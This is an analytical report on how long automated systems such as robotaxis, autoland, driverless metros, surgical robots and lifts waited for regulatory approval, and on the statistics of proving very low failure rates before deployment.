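Waymo didn't carry even its own employees without a driver in San Francisco until March 2022, more than three years after it received that permit. The DMV issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo in September 2021, and California DMV (2021) explains that each company still needed the CPUC's authorisation for commercial passenger service. Waymo applied for it in December 2022. The city's fire chief and transport officials objected that driverless cars had blocked fire engines and buses. The CPUC postponed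 its vote, then approved the service on 10 August 2023.

The approval lag in San Francisco was therefore at most about 17 months, from the first employee rides to the vote, and was probably closer to the eight months that the application took. Waymo used some of that time to expand its tests. After the vote, it kept a waiting list for another ten months, although no regulator required one.

On 21 November 2025 the DMV let Waymo operate across the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo then had to submit an updated request to the CPUC, which it filed on 28 January 2026, 68 days after the DMV's decision. It supplemented the request in May, and the CPUC approved it on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

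The CPUC's approval came almost nine months after the DMV's, and Waymo took a little over two of those months to file. Waymo opened in San Diego on 1 September, 18 days after the CPUC's approval. It opened the same day in Denver and Tampa, which needed no approval from California. The short gap after the CPUC's approval suggests that San Diego was ready and waiting, but if it had been ready in the spring, it is odd that Denver and Tampa were not open by then. Waymo probably prepares cities in batches, and the number it can prepare at once may have set the date. The CPUC could have delayed San Diego by anything from nothing to about seven months.

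California requires permits and is the strictest of the states where Waymo operates, but it has well over half of the company's cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each metropolitan area. San Francisco has more than 1,200 cars and Los Angeles more than 900. Phoenix has over 500, though its service area is slightly larger than San Francisco's, and Austin has over 300.

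### Why the comparison between places is rough

Arizona, Texas and California differ in driving conditions as well as laws. Phoenix has wide, straight roads and little rain, while San Francisco has hills, fog and crowds of pedestrians. Arizona had both lax rules and easy driving conditions, so either could explain why driverless service started there.

Density makes driving harder, but it also gives each car more customers, and passengers in San Francisco were used to paying a lot for a ride. Once the software could handle the city, Waymo had good commercial reasons to accept California's paperwork.

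Waymo also chose where to operate, so comparing launch dates with the strictness of state law would measure the company's preferences along with the effect of the law. It tested in Arizona partly because the state welcomed it, and its engineers live near San Francisco. What the software learns in one city is also useful in the next, so Austin benefited from years of driving in California.

Waymo has said that the cities in its safety comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so the comparison does not show how well its cars would cope with snow in Boston or New York. Denver's first winter with the service should help to answer that question.

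### New York and Britain

New York State lets companies test self-driving cars only with a person behind the wheel. In August 2025 New York City gave Waymo its first permit to test in the city, for eight cars, each with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited driverless service outside the city, but she withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers had opposed it.

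The strong claim is most plausible in New York. It has the country's largest taxi market, Waymo wants to enter it, and the cars already work in a dense city on the other side of the country. Even so, the bar has probably caused only a modest delay so far. Waymo could not offer driverless service in any dense city until about 2022, and it reached most of its present cities only in 2025 and 2026. Without the bar, New York might have the service by now, or Waymo might still be launching in easier cities first. Once Waymo has shown it can drive in snow, each year the bar remains will add to the delay.

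Britain chose to write a full approval system first. Its law commissions, which advise the government on reform, began studying the subject in 2018 and reported in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Under the Act, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before it can legally drive itself, and a named company is then responsible for how it behaves. Operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board also need a licence.

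The safety standard in the Act is at least that of a "careful and competent" human driver. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers. To show that it meets the standard, Waymo would have to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, and it says nobody records how many miles such people drive.

The government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027, nine years after the study began. In June 2025 it announced that it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services earlier, from spring 2026. For much of the nine years, the wait delayed no services, because no company had a driverless service ready for British roads. Waymo announced its plans for London only in October 2025. From about then, British law could become what held back deployment, and the government intended the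 early pilots to prevent this.

### Driverless trucks

Trucks have followed much the same history. Texas has permitted driverless trucks since 2017, but Aurora, the first company to regularly haul commercial freight there in heavy trucks with no driver, began only in spring 2025, between Dallas and Houston. It soon put human observers back in the cab at a truck manufacturer's request. California banned self-driving heavy trucks for years but has now adopted rules that allow permits for them. California DMV explains that the rules also require the trucks to take a reasonably direct route. The Teamsters union sued the department in August 2026 to challenge the new rules, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). California's ban must have affected where companies tested and which routes they planned, but it can't explain why regular driverless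 freight service took eight years to begin in Texas.

### Cars without pedals

No federal agency in the United States licenses a car's ability to drive itself. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA can order a recall. Waymo uses ordinary models that still have a steering wheel and pedals, so it has never needed federal approval to remove the driver.

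NHTSA's safety standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to remove the pedals can ask the agency for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro applied in 2018 for a small, slow delivery vehicle and received its exemption in February 2020, about 16 months after applying. General Motors applied in February 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi it had designed for Cruise without a steering wheel. NHTSA had not decided by July 2024, when General Motors shelved the vehicle. The company blamed regulatory uncertainty and said a conventional model would be cheaper.

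Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tried another way, declaring in 2022 that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, already met the standards. NHTSA began investigating that declaration in March 2023. In August 2025 it closed the investigation and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, and Zoox had to withdraw the declaration. Within about a month Zoox was offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas, which suggests that federal rules had been holding it back, at least towards the end. A commercial service needed a further exemption.

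Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since Tesla plans to mass-produce it. By July 2026 Tesla had started making Cybercabs but had not yet deployed them widely, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said the performance requirements would stay, so such a car would still have to stop as quickly as any other. He said that the standards do not strictly require a steering wheel, but that some of their wording refers to one indirectly. The agency is also considering dropping the requirement for mirrors.

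These changes would remove a real obstacle for Tesla and Zoox, but they would have made little difference to passengers so far, because the company that provides most of the country's driverless rides uses cars that still have pedals. A purpose-built vehicle may be cheaper and roomier, but a conventional car can make the same trips.

NHTSA is also planning its first standards for how automated cars behave on the road. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency wants to define the skills such a car needs, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He said he wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether their vehicles comply (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Manufacturers would presumably still certify their own cars, without needing prior approval. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) goes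 further and proposes mandatory testing and certification for AI systems that act in the physical world.

### When regulators take permission back

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its employees had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The CPUC had allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides at any hour only ten weeks before the suspension.

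The suspension applied only in California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide within days. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later resumed some driving with people behind the wheel, but General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than ten billion dollars on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Texas and Arizona would have let Cruise continue, so the business ended partly because its partners, passengers and owner had lost confidence in it.

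California's action against Waymo in November 2026 was narrower. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, but rides on city streets continued. The restriction covers deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

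Waymo had known for months about its cars' problem with freeway construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall over construction zones. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Under self-certification, Waymo could decide for itself when to resume freeway rides, and it did so later in the year, believing it had fixed the fault.

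The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes does not cover any of this, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles, and driving into a work zone without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July 2026 NHTSA also told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. California's latest rules deal with part of that problem by letting local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, according to Sierra Daily News.

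On freeways, too, permission came long before use. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that Waymo's first driverless test permit already covered highways with speed limits of 65 miles an hour. Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public seven years later, in November 2025, and then only to selected passengers.

After the California order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had the service. If the company had thought its cars were ready and the regulator mistaken, it could have continued the rides in the other three states. To resume freeway rides in California, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones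 and emergency vehicles. The department has not said how long its review will take. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

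## Estimating the lag from the four histories

Waymo's deployment lag, counted from its first driverless ride in October 2015, is just over two years in Arizona, almost eight in San Francisco, and 11 so far in New York. The lag varies just as much in the other histories.

### How much the choice of dates matters

| System | Count starts | Count stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Devon demonstration, July 1950 | Military accepts it on the Vulcan, 1961 | 11 years |
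| Automatic landing | Devon demonstration, July 1950 | Caravelle gets its Category III certificate, December 1968 | 18 years |
| Automatic landing | Devon demonstration, July 1950 | Trident gets its Category IIIA certificate, May 1972 | 22 years |
| Airliner without pilots | Devon demonstration, July 1950 | Not yet | Over 76 years |
| Metro trains | Berlin test, 1928 | Lille opens an unattended line, 1983 | 55 years |
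| Metro trains | First passengers in Paris, April 1952 | Lille opens an unattended line, 1983 | 31 years |
| AutoHaul ore trains | Rio Tinto launches its programme, 2008 | Accreditation, May 2018 | 10 years |
| AutoHaul ore trains | Supervised running, early 2017 | Accreditation, May 2018 | 15 months |
| ROBODOC | First patient, November 1992 | German certificate, 1994 | 2 years |
| ROBODOC | First patient, November 1992 | American clearance, August 2008 | Almost 16 years |
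| Robotaxis | Austin ride, October 2015 | Arizona's terms, March 2018 | 2 years 5 months |
| Robotaxis | Austin ride, October 2015 | San Francisco approval, August 2023 | Almost 8 years |
| Robotaxis | Austin ride, October 2015 | New York, not yet | Over 11 years |

For the five systems that have permission somewhere, the shortest finished counts average about nine years and the longest about 22.

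The choice of start date affects the estimate most for AutoHaul. In 2008 Rio Tinto had planned a driverless train but had not built one, so the ten years to accreditation mostly measure how long it took to build the train.

For automatic landing, the lag estimate depends most on the stop date. The 1968 certificate covered one function with two pilots watching, and 18 years is a fair lag for that. People who agree about every event may still disagree about whether aviation accepted automation in 18 years or has failed to do so in 76.

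For metros, the opening date has to stand in for the date of permission, because histories rarely record when inspectors approved a line. The 31-year lag for Lille therefore includes construction time.

### How much of the wait was approval

Nobody recorded when any of these systems became reliable enough, so we can only put limits on the approval lag. The lower limit is zero, since a machine may have become good enough just before it got its certificate. The upper limit is the time between the first date the machine could conceivably have been ready, such as the Trident's first fully automatic landing, and its certification.

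| Case | Whole lag | Approval lag | Would removing the rule alone have brought use forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident, to Category IIIA | 22 years | 0 to 8 years, probably near the low end | Perhaps, by a few years at most |
| Paris Line 1, from automatic driving (1972) to unattended service (2012) | 40 years | None visible after 1983 | No |
| AutoHaul, from 2008 | 10 years | 0 to 15 months | By months, if at all |
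| ROBODOC in the United States | Almost 16 years | 0 to 14 years | Yes, perhaps by ten years or more |
| Waymo near Phoenix | 2 years 5 months | None | No |
| Waymo in San Francisco | Almost 8 years | 0 to 17 months | Probably, by months |
| Waymo in New York | Over 11 years | Unfinished | Perhaps, by a year or so |

The 14-year upper limit on ROBODOC's lag assumes that the robot was good enough when Germany certified it. Given the dislocated hips in the German trial, several years is a more believable maximum.

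The split also depends on how reliable a machine has to be to count as ready. By the standard the military applied to the Vulcan in 1961, airliners might have been ready at about the same time, which would make the Trident's approval lag about 11 years. By the airlines' stricter standard, most of those years went into engineering. The events are the same in both versions, so measuring them more carefully would not settle which is right.

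Engineering time and approval time may be even harder to separate for newer systems. According to a survey cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a central obstacle to AI in aviation is that engineers develop a neural network by repeatedly retraining it on data, while aviation standards expect a fixed sequence of documented stages. If engineers and regulators have not agreed how to show that a system is reliable, nobody can say when the engineering ended and the wait for approval began.

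### Would removing the rule have helped?

The answers in the last column rely on places where the rule was weaker or absent, because nobody can rerun these histories without it. Near Phoenix and on Line 1 in Paris, permission was available years before unattended service began, so something other than a lack of permission caused the wait.

ROBODOC is the only case in which a rule probably delayed sales by a decade, yet its approval lag may have been zero, because a rule can hold back a machine that isn't good enough. Forecasting when hospitals will buy a robot requires knowing whether the rule is the binding constraint, but judging whether patients lost anything by waiting requires the approval lag, which is much harder to estimate.

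Dai and colleagues argue that the binding constraints on automated transport are coordination and regulation. Their example is a car that mishandles a stopped school bus, which regulators treat as a broken rule rather than a slightly lower score. But such a car is also not reliable enough, so the example supports the technological explanation equally well.

### Counting the cases that have not finished

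Averages of finished cases leave out the systems that are still waiting, which tend to be the slowest. Statisticians call these unfinished cases censored, meaning we know only that the lag is longer than the time elapsed so far. Survival analysis can include them, as it does in medical studies where some patients are still alive at the end.

The lag between demonstration and permission to run unattended was about two years for robotaxis, ending with Arizona's terms in 2018, and 31 years for metro trains, ending with Lille. Three other systems still don't have permission: a robot that operates on soft tissue, with the lag counted generously from STAR's work on pigs in 2016; a bone-milling robot with no surgeon in charge, counted from 1992; and an airliner without pilots, counted from 1950.

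The usual method, Kaplan–Meier, updates the share of systems still waiting each time one gets permission. It multiplies the previous share by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of systems waiting just before that time and d is the number that get permission at that time.

| Years since demonstration | Systems still waiting | What happens | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Robotaxis get permission | 4/5 = 80% |
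| 10 | 4 | Soft-tissue robot's record ends, without permission | 80% |
| 31 | 3 | Metro trains get permission | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 34 | 2 | Bone-milling robot's record ends, without permission | 53% |
| 76 | 1 | Airliner's record ends, without permission | 53% |

The lag averages about 17 years in the two finished cases. With the unfinished cases included, more than half the systems are still waiting after 31 years, so the median lag is unknown. Counting the robotaxi lag from the 2007 urban race would lengthen it from two years to ten but leave the final share still waiting at about half.

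Five cases can illustrate the method but are too few to produce a useful estimate. Under the standard formula, the 95 percent range for that final share is roughly 5 to 100 percent. The method also assumes that a system whose record ends early has the same prospects as the others, which is doubtful here. Airliners may never fly without pilots. A project can also be abandoned, as Cruise's was, and treating it as unfinished assumes that it might still have succeeded.

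### Why famous cases mislead

Machines usually become famous by succeeding after a long struggle or by failing in public, and much less is recorded about those that engineers quietly dropped. Leaving those out makes the typical lag look too short. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes three technologies that engineers had demonstrated in realistic conditions but that never reached a new aircraft: drag-reducing grooves called riblets, coatings that insects don't stick to, and active flow control. A review team blamed problems such as maintenance and wear, along with the difficulty of certifying active flow control.

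The four histories also leave out machines that spread quickly and without argument, which makes the lag look too long. All four concern work in which a failure can kill, so governments or their agencies were involved in every one. We therefore can't tell from them how long deployment takes when regulators are mostly uninvolved. Automatic lifts and algorithmic trading give some idea, although they are also hand-picked. According to Quartz's *automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*, the economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 census that automation had since eliminated.

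### Automatic lifts

Busy office buildings got lifts without operators only in 1950, long after private houses did. Nichols, in *The Evolution of Elevators*, dates lift buttons to 1892, so the lag was 58 years.

Engineering explains a lot of that. The first push-button lifts answered one call at a time, and passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. In May 1925 engineers at the lift maker Otis applied for a patent on a fully operatorless system that would pick up everyone travelling in the same direction, according to Elevator World. Otis advertised this kind of lift from 1926, but building owners typically didn't use it where traffic was heavy. It still had manual doors, possibly because the powered doors of the time seemed unsafe without an operator, though this is Elevator World's guess. Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948. The 1950 office lift therefore came 25 years after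 the patent application and two years after automatic doors.

Owners had a financial reason to want operatorless lifts. In 1927 an Otis employee calculated that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year. Yet in May 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, still thought operatorless lifts impractical in busy offices. As Elevator World recounts, he applied for a patent on lifts that staff would run from a console while watching the passengers on closed-circuit television. Time's *Goods & Services* later reported Otis's claim that a new electronic system had solved the problem and cost only 2.5 percent more to install than operator-run lifts.

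Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, puts more weight on fear. He dates the driverless lift to 1900 and describes passengers who walked in, saw no operator and walked out. He says the turning point was a strike by New York's operators in 1945, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and led building owners to demand a change. Fear may well have slowed the lifts' adoption, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the early machines could not have handled an office crowd even if passengers had trusted them.

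Once automatic lifts were good enough, they replaced operators quickly. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president cited in Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The Empire State Building's managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years.

Rules hindered some conversions to automatic operation. The landlord of a 20-storey apartment block on Park Avenue needed a state administrator's permission to convert its lifts, and the permission came with ten conditions. In *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (1957), a New York Supreme Court judge upheld a requirement for an extra lobby attendant, which must have reduced the savings on wages, but rejected one for almost $4,000 worth of floor indicators. Other rules accommodated automatic lifts. A municipal code on eCode360, for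 example, requires a competent operator in every passenger lift except fully automatic ones.

The operators' union in Chicago began a campaign against automatic lifts in 1953. By then manufacturers were already calling the city the national leader in fully automatic office lifts, according to a clipping on Pessimists Archive. None of these rules or campaigns explains why offices had no such lifts before 1950.

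### Algorithmic trading

Computers were trading shares by themselves long before regulators wrote rules for them. NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down* (2012) describes how Thomas Peterffy wired a Nasdaq terminal to his own computer in 1987, which then traded without him. A Nasdaq official objected that traders had to enter every order through the keyboard, and gave him a week to comply. Peterffy's engineers built a robot with rubber fingers that typed the orders. Exchanges began to allow direct connections in the 1990s.

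Permission for unattended trading therefore took about a week, while permission to plug in a computer took between three and 12 years. The keyboard rule forced Peterffy to build an otherwise unnecessary machine but barely delayed the trading.

The longer wait was for a market that a computer could use. Peterffy was already pricing options by computer in 1977, when traders still shouted their orders in a pit. Nasdaq had displayed prices electronically since 1971 but did not carry out trades electronically until 1984. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, smaller brokers and members of the New York Stock Exchange had limited the original design because they feared losing business. After the crash of October 1987, when many Nasdaq dealers stopped answering their telephones, Nasdaq sped up automation by making its electronic system compulsory for them.

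Rules aimed at the computers themselves came 23 years after Peterffy automated his trading. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, voted to make brokers run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. SEC (2010) cites an estimate that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, already accounted for more than half of American share trading. High-frequency trading still had no legal definition in June 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*.

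Regulators allowed automated trading before it was adequately reliable, so this market had no approval lag. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of erroneous orders because it lacked adequate safeguards, and it agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the new rule (SEC, 2013). Regulators probably tolerated this because trading errors cost money but don't injure anyone, so how quickly automated trading was deployed is a poor guide to the lag in surgery or driving.

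### Published estimates

Medical researchers often cite 17 years as the time from research to practice, which is close to automatic landing's 18 only by coincidence. *How long does biomedical research take?* notes that three studies arrived at 17 years while measuring different, overlapping parts of the process. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that were comparable, because they measured different things between different dates. Deployment lags should be measured from the first demonstration rather than from the underlying research, and most would then be shorter than 17 years.

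*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how the time from research to application could shrink from 17 years to 17 months in an emergency. Governments changed the funding, the urgency and the approval procedures at the same time, so the vaccine case doesn't show how much of the usual delay came from the procedures alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) measures the lag from a point closer to adequate reliability. It estimates that medical AI often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use after matching human diagnostic accuracy in research settings. That is much longer than the 15 to 17 months that approval could have added to AutoHaul or to Waymo in San Francisco. But the estimate also includes the time needed to train doctors and fit the software into hospital work, so the delay from approval alone could be just as short.

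The most relevant numerical data come from engineering. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, compared how long technologies took to mature at NASA and in the US Department of Energy's nuclear programme, and concluded that the times were very similar. This finding is weak because they tried 33 ways of converting the nuclear scores to NASA's scale and adjusted some of them to improve the match.

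Their raw nuclear data are more useful. The data cover 27 assessments of equipment for handling dangerous materials, with the time from each assessment to operation. The median was about two years and the longest five and a half, even though every prototype had to pass a safety review first. Each was a one-off for the government's own use, so nobody had to win over customers or prove a production line. All of the listed equipment went into operation, so the list has the same selection problem as the famous cases.

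Long lags are also common where no certification is required. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites electrification, in which factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to see large productivity gains because they had to redesign their buildings and their work. Mechanical telephone switches existed in the 1880s, but AT&T did not start replacing its operators with them until the late 1910s and took decades more to finish. The switches paid for themselves only in larger markets, and almost everything else AT&T did depended on the operators.

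## How much operation it takes to prove a system safe

Testers can estimate a machine's failure rate only by running it until it fails, or for a very long time without a failure. For fatal crashes, this can take longer than the machine's whole working life. Nobody could therefore have recorded the date when a machine became reliable enough to avoid the rarest failures, and regulators have to rely on other evidence.

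### The failure-free bound

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be one landing, one mile or one prescription. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record unlikely. For confidence C, the chance of the clean record must be no more than 1 − C:

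e^(−pn) ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to show that the probability of failure per trial is below p. After n trials without a failure, the tester can conclude only that this probability is below about 3/n.

| Claim | Failure-free operation needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (American roads, 2013) | 3.9 million miles |
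| At most one accident in ten million landings (autoland) | 30 million landings |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (American roads, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| At most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

Trident crews had made about 50,000 automatic landings by 1980. Even if all of them had been perfect, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 17,000, which is 600 times the target rate.

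Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles almost exactly match the distance in the table for road deaths. But that distance applies only if nobody died, and the national death rate covers freeways and country roads as well as the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

In Utah, where an AI system can prescribe acne treatments, doctors review its first 500 prescriptions. Even if all 500 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or 6,000 mistakes per million prescriptions, which may be acceptable for a skin cream.

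A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. The 95 percent confidence level means that a machine whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20, not that a machine that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers someone who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. That person should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000.

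### How many miles prove a car safe

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

Real cars do crash, so the RAND report *Driving to Safety* calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent. The standard error in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96/√x, which falls to 0.2 at about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars 400 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

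Proving that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers can take even longer. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it were 5 percent lower, the test would need 215 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which doesn't use that distribution, and it matters little for the 11 billion figure, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance.

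The assumption of 100 cars is easier to challenge. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company could normally have that many cars on the road only after regulators had let it sell them. Although it could sell them earlier for supervised driving, the supervisors would prevent some of the crashes it needed to count.

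A rule requiring statistical proof of fewer deaths before deployment would therefore block even a perfect car for years. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. California's series of permits is a rough example of this approach.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about injury rates accumulates faster. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. They estimated that detecting a 20 percent reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo's researchers found a clear reduction after only 7.1 million miles because the reduction was about 80 percent. A machine that is only slightly better than people may therefore take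 longer to approve than one that is much better, even if both are reliable enough.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation regulators expect a system whose failure would be catastrophic to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, one such system would have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many of them.

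In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can run software long enough to prove that it fails at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

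They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how quickly a program improves as testers fix its bugs, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years.

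Bugs that often cause errors show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and the only way to find out is to run the repaired program for a long time again.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the voting system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, its chance of failing in any hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

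Programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million test inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different versions tend to fail on the same ones. Small tests can miss these joint failures. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in ten million, testers would probably not see a joint failure in a century of running the system.

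### How aviation certifies what it cannot test

Engineers certified the Trident by calculation. They measured how often each physical part failed, built channels with no parts in common, and used fault trees to combine the probabilities. This works when parts wear out separately and at known rates. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of mistakes in its design, and every copy contains the same mistakes.

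The 1980s standard for airliner software set no failure rate, because its drafters concluded that no method could estimate one with enough confidence. Instead, it specified how developers should write, check and document the code. Littlewood and Strigini thought this gave far less assurance than regulators needed.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, the first airliner to rely on digital flight controls, knowing that the evidence was incomplete. *Design for Validation* cites Brian Perry, its head of avionics, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The A320 therefore lends little support to the strong claim, since the authority approved it without full verification, which testing could not have supplied anyway.

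Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

British nuclear regulators did not let a plant's safety case assume that software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, a rate testers can check with about 30,000 trials. Operators therefore had to add separate protection, and engineers had to show that it did not share the software's faults.

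### Why learned systems are harder to certify

Programmers write ordinary software to meet stated requirements, and an inspector can trace each line back to one of them. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, so it has no such lines to trace. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that critical systems need a failure rate of about one per 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee.

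A mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that the description may not match the world. Many tasks that learned models do, such as recognising a pedestrian or diagnosing a rash, have no complete formal description.

Dai and colleagues add that a system controlling a physical process must stay within its limits at every step, not only at the end. They recommend that the model only propose actions, and that a separate mechanism with explicit constraints decide which to allow.

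Aviation regulators are adapting their methods slowly. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that assist people or share work with them, but not models that act without supervision. It assumes that training stops before approval. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the model on data it has not seen.

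An FAA roadmap distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, and recommends introducing AI in small steps. A modest failure rate can be acceptable in a learned model that advises a crew, if the pilots catch its mistakes. A model that replaces a pilot would have to meet a standard that nobody yet knows how to verify.

### What changes for AI agents

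AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in some ways. A company can run thousands of copies at once and try them on cases that people have already settled. Butler and Finelli's argument also has an exception for slow systems. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in service, 32 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month.

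Many agents would make decisions slowly, since a legal or medical agent might decide a few dozen cases a day. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error, but many copies working at once could get through them quickly.

Experts still have to check whether each answer is right, which would take 5,000 hours for 30,000 cases at ten minutes each. Past cases are also imperfect tests, because the file records only what people did at the time. If an agent would have ordered a different blood test, the file has no result for that test.

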